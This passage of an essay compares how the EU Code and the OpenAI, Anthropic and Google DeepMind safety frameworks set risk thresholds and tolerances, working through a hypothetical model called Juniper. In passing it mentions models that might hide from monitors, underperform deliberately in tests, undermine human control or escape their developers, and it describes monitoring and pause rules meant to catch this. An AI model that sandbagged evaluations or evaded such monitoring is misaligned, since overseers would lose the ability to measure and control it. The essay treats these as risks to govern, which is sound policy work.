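"Minimize" alone would mean reducing the risk as far as possible. "Sufficiently" lets OpenAI stop at some earlier, unspecified point. OpenAI sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, which might be the share of dangerous requests a model has to refuse, but its framework gives no figures for these thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the framework for not stating a level of assurance and concludes that it isn't much of a commitment. That seems right about residual risk, because an outsider can check whether OpenAI has safeguards but has no standard for judging whether they are good enough.

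Anthropic's "strong argument" standard applies to the reasoning and doesn't specify how low the risk has to be. The phrase "significantly more likely" is also relative, so the risk it permits depends on how likely the harm already was. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Until such a system exists, Anthropic's executives judge the company's own arguments.

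Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Its framework also lets it accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so this judgement could undo most of the protections the rest of the framework requires. Google doesn't explain how it would compare the benefits with the risks.

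The people who apply these standards work for companies that benefit from releasing models, and the checks on them vary. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so members depend on the leaders they advise for reappointment. Anthropic has to show its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder to hide a weak argument from staff who could recognise it. Google doesn't name the people or committee responsible, so outsiders can't tell how independent they are.

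### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a company has trained a model called Juniper. It can guide a novice through making a known biological agent, automate attacks on moderately defended networks, finish research tasks that would take a person several days, and persuade people better than professionals can. It shows no sign of being able to hide from its monitors. The table shows which limit each ability would reach under each framework.

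| Ability | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological help for novices | The provider's own CBRN tier | High | Non-novel weapons threshold | Critical level if the expected harm is "severe", otherwise probably the tracked level |
| Automated network attacks | The provider's own cyber tier | High | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Critical level if the expected harm is "severe", otherwise none |
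| Research tasks of several days | The provider's own loss of control tier, if it covers research | Probably High | None, since Juniper can't replace the whole research staff | None, unless Juniper has already sped up AI progress |
| Persuasion | The provider's own manipulation tier | None | None | Possibly the exploratory manipulation level |

OpenAI has the clearest limits for biology and cyber, because Juniper's abilities closely match its descriptions of High. It is less certain whether Juniper would reach High for research. It would have to help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer, and a model that completes some long tasks may be unreliable at others. Under OpenAI's document for regulators, Juniper would reach Tier 2 for both CBRN and cyber.

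The EU Code column depends on tiers that the provider writes. Juniper would probably reach the biology, cyber and AI research tiers in METR's template. Another provider could set its tiers high enough that Juniper reached none of them, but it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

The frameworks differ most on persuasion. Only the EU Code requires the company to decide whether the risk from harmful manipulation is acceptable. Google's level might apply, but only if Juniper changed both beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and this would plausibly lead to severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion as a category, since a risk that needs a response from society may still need one from the company. But restoring OpenAI's old Critical threshold wouldn't settle Juniper's case, because it described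 a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief, which is far beyond outperforming a professional canvasser.

Once Juniper has reached a limit, the consequences depend on what the company wants to do with it.

| Stage | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Lighter tests at points the provider chooses; development continues only if the risk is acceptable | Security at the High standard | Security measures that form part of ASL-3 | Security at level 2+, or another level that Google judges adequate |
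| Internal use | Use continues only if the risk is acceptable | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | A published analysis within 30 days if Juniper significantly raises the risk from misalignment or automated research | No extra deployment safeguards for misuse |
| Release | A full assessment and a Model Report | Safeguards against misuse that sufficiently minimise the risk | Filters and the other ASL-3 protections, with a published analysis if Juniper is significantly more capable than earlier models | Safeguards, a safety case for any critical level, and internal approval |

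None of these rules automatically stops Juniper's training. OpenAI's written requirement to halt applies only at the Critical level, and a provider under the EU Code has to stop only if it finds the risk unacceptable. The main restrictions therefore come at release, when the company has already paid for the training and may have been using the model for months.

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has misuse thresholds that would require special safeguards before Juniper's wide internal use. Juniper is High in cyber, which according to the LessWrong post is the only category in OpenAI's framework that directly triggers safeguards against misalignment. If Juniper had the same biological and research abilities but couldn't hack, OpenAI would need those safeguards only under a separate rule for models that can carry out a long, harmful plan without human direction.

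OpenAI's recent practice would catch Juniper earlier than its framework does. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that a company should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. A company can apply these rules without deciding which threshold a model has reached, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence at each stage is good enough.

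Suppose Juniper passes through all these stages and its safeguards leave an added risk of 0.4 in 10,000 a year. Alder rejected that level of risk and Birch accepted it. A company using any of the four sets of rules could make either decision.

### When competitors take more risk

All three companies allow a competitor's behaviour to influence how much risk they accept, but under different conditions.

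OpenAI can reduce its safeguards in a risk category if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

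OpenAI can take competitors into account without meeting these demanding conditions. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce when this makes the group more willing to recommend a release.

Google DeepMind's thresholds for misuse don't depend on competitors' models. But when Google decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If an equally capable model is available with few safeguards, Google considers the risk added by its own release probably low. A competitor's weak safeguards can therefore make it easier for Google to release a model that has crossed a threshold. Google doesn't promise to announce such a decision or to keep its model safer than the competitor's.

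Anthropic has commitments to delay development and deployment that depend on its position in the race:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make such arguments, it will wait until it matches or exceeds their protection.

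Both promises apply only to models that have crossed the automated research threshold, so neither covers Juniper. They also don't cover a close race in which one of several competitors is careless. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It separately promises to make a significant effort to adopt competitors' better safeguards when the cost is comparable. That promise applies whether or not a model has crossed the threshold, but it doesn't necessarily involve a delay.

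Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The new approach therefore favours going ahead when the evidence about competitors is poor.

Anthropic's rules on marginal risk are better. They apply if Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises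 to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

The argument for such provisions is that one company can't control the total risk. Suppose Alder withholds a well-protected version of Juniper while a competitor sells a similar model without protections. Anyone planning an attack would use the competitor's model, so Alder's decision would prevent very little harm. Alder might also fall behind and do less safety research, which Anthropic worries could happen to it.

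This reasoning works best for misuse, because attackers can choose the least protected model. It is much weaker for loss of control, because each model that might escape its developer's control adds a source of danger, however many such models already exist. Google's framework broadly fits this distinction. It lists other public models as a consideration when deciding whether to release a model that could help attackers, but not when the danger comes from AI research or misalignment. OpenAI's adjustment clause covers all its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement, and Anthropic's marginal-risk rules don't separate the two kinds of danger either.

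The main objection is risk creep, in which companies together raise the accepted risk without anyone deciding to. Suppose each company thinks a 10% increase over the existing risk is too small to be meaningful. After eight releases that each add 10%, the risk has more than doubled (1.1 to the power of 8 is about 2.1), even though every company could truthfully report that its own model made little difference.

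A promise to remain safer than a competitor doesn't prevent this either. If the competitor's safeguards stop 50% of the added risk, a company whose safeguards stop 90% could weaken them until they stop only 55% and still be safer than the competitor. Its residual risk would be 4.5 times as high, since 45% of the added risk would remain instead of 10%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might rule this out, but only if OpenAI interprets "meaningfully" strictly.

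A limit that applies to every developer would address both the argument and the objection. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic's reasoning implied it should push harder for regulation than it was. Anthropic has since proposed legislation that could let a government agency block dangerous releases, which partly answers their criticism. In the EU, the AI Office has told companies to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances. This restriction helps only if the Office is willing to reject a company's claim that its circumstances are exceptional.

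### Acting when a threshold can't be ruled out

Companies often can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold, so Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes acted as if it had. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI did it for biology two months later. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework now gives the practice as an example of a safety margin.

Companies need to treat unclear test results as a reason for safeguards because many tests can give a firm answer in only one direction. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the work, but a model that answers them all might still fail to notice that the novice has contaminated a sample. OpenAI explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't prove that it has. Without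 this practice, a company could use its own ignorance as a reason to release a model without safeguards.

OpenAI applies the same principle to other kinds of uncertainty. If a model might be deliberately underperforming in tests, OpenAI can use a conservative upper estimate of what the model could do. When the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in 2026 raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

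In Google's framework, a model reaches the stealth level when Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

This is a sensible way to handle weak evidence, but the company still needs a tolerance. Suppose testers give Juniper 20 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. After 300 straight failures, the upper limit would be about 1%. Whether the company has "ruled out" the ability depends on which of those rates it considers low enough and how much more it is willing to spend on testing.

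The practice also comes under more pressure when caution could do more harm to the business. Biology filters affect a small share of requests, while halting development could make a company lose its market position. When OpenAI couldn't rule out in August 2026 that Astra was Critical, it paused only some of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported at the time that OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and had not classified the model as Critical. OpenAI gave it that classification only on 1 September.

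The practice becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model passes the available tests, the company can't rule out that each has reached the threshold, so the finding no longer helps it decide which model needs the most protection. The company then needs harder tests or direct evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices.

Treating Juniper as High requires OpenAI to add safeguards, but even if that decision about the threshold is correct, it doesn't establish how much risk may remain after OpenAI adds them.

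### Proposals for explicit limits

A company that set a risk threshold first, as Koessler and colleagues advised in 2024, would have to explain why, for example, help for novices is dangerous enough to require safeguards but a small improvement on a search engine is not.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made more specific proposals in 2025 in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories, which include familiar ones such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, but also discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They advised companies and governments to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data is limited and the technology is changing quickly. Setting thresholds now instead of waiting for better science is reasonable, provided that somebody revises them when the evidence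 improves.

Regulators can derive a limit from an overall target, as they did in aviation. Records at the time suggested that serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so the target for all system failures combined was 1 in 10 million per flight-hour. The regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the target by 100 to get a limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for each.

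AI developers have no comparable accident record, but they could still divide a total risk limit among their models. Suppose a government allowed the whole industry to add 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a biological catastrophe. If ten companies each had two models on the market, an equal share would be 1 in 200,000 a year per model. This would prevent many small additions from exceeding the total, which limits set separately for each model can't do. The government would have to reduce the shares as more models appeared, and developers would probably argue about who should get the largest share.

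British nuclear regulation treats risk above one level as unacceptable and risk below a lower level as broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk resembles the rule for this middle range, but a nuclear operator also has an upper limit it can't exceed, however expensive further improvements are.

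### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Independent graders have found that the absence of stated tolerances is part of a wider weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed how twelve companies identify, analyse, and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The median score was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve could score 54%.

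These scores measure how well a framework describes risk management, not how safe the company's models are. A company with a detailed process could score high and still accept more risk than a competitor with a vague one. Even a framework that combined the good practices of every company would score well below 100%, which suggests that some important practices are missing or weak across the industry.

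The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index uses newer evidence, up to June 2026, and covers what nine companies do as well as what they have written. It therefore reflects their overall conduct better but tests their risk tolerances less directly. Both assessments came before OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026, and companies have revised several of the frameworks since the 2025 scores.

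### Would the numbers mean anything?

The usual objection to numerical limits is that the numbers would look more precise than the evidence behind them. OpenAI wants to develop safety cases for training but doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Anthropic likewise says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Under these conditions, an estimate of 1 in 37,000 for a biological attack would be far more precise than the evidence justifies. It could also be harmful if executives trusted it more than the experts who produced it did.

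This is a strong objection to estimating risk precisely but a weaker one to publishing a tolerance, because a company can decide how much risk to accept even if it struggles to measure whether a model complies.

A rough estimate can also be enough to show whether a model exceeds a limit. Suppose experts estimate that, with safeguards in place, Juniper would raise the annual chance of an attack by between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000. Alder accepts at most 1 in 100,000, so it has to hold Juniper back even if the lowest estimate is right. Birch accepts up to 1 in 10,000, which falls inside the range, so it also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. If it applied the "cannot rule out" principle, it would compare its limit with the top of the range and hold Juniper back until it had better safeguards or better evidence.

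A company could still influence the result by choosing optimistic experts. But if it published the tolerance, the range and the rule for uncertainty, other experts could challenge the estimate without guessing how much risk the company would accept.
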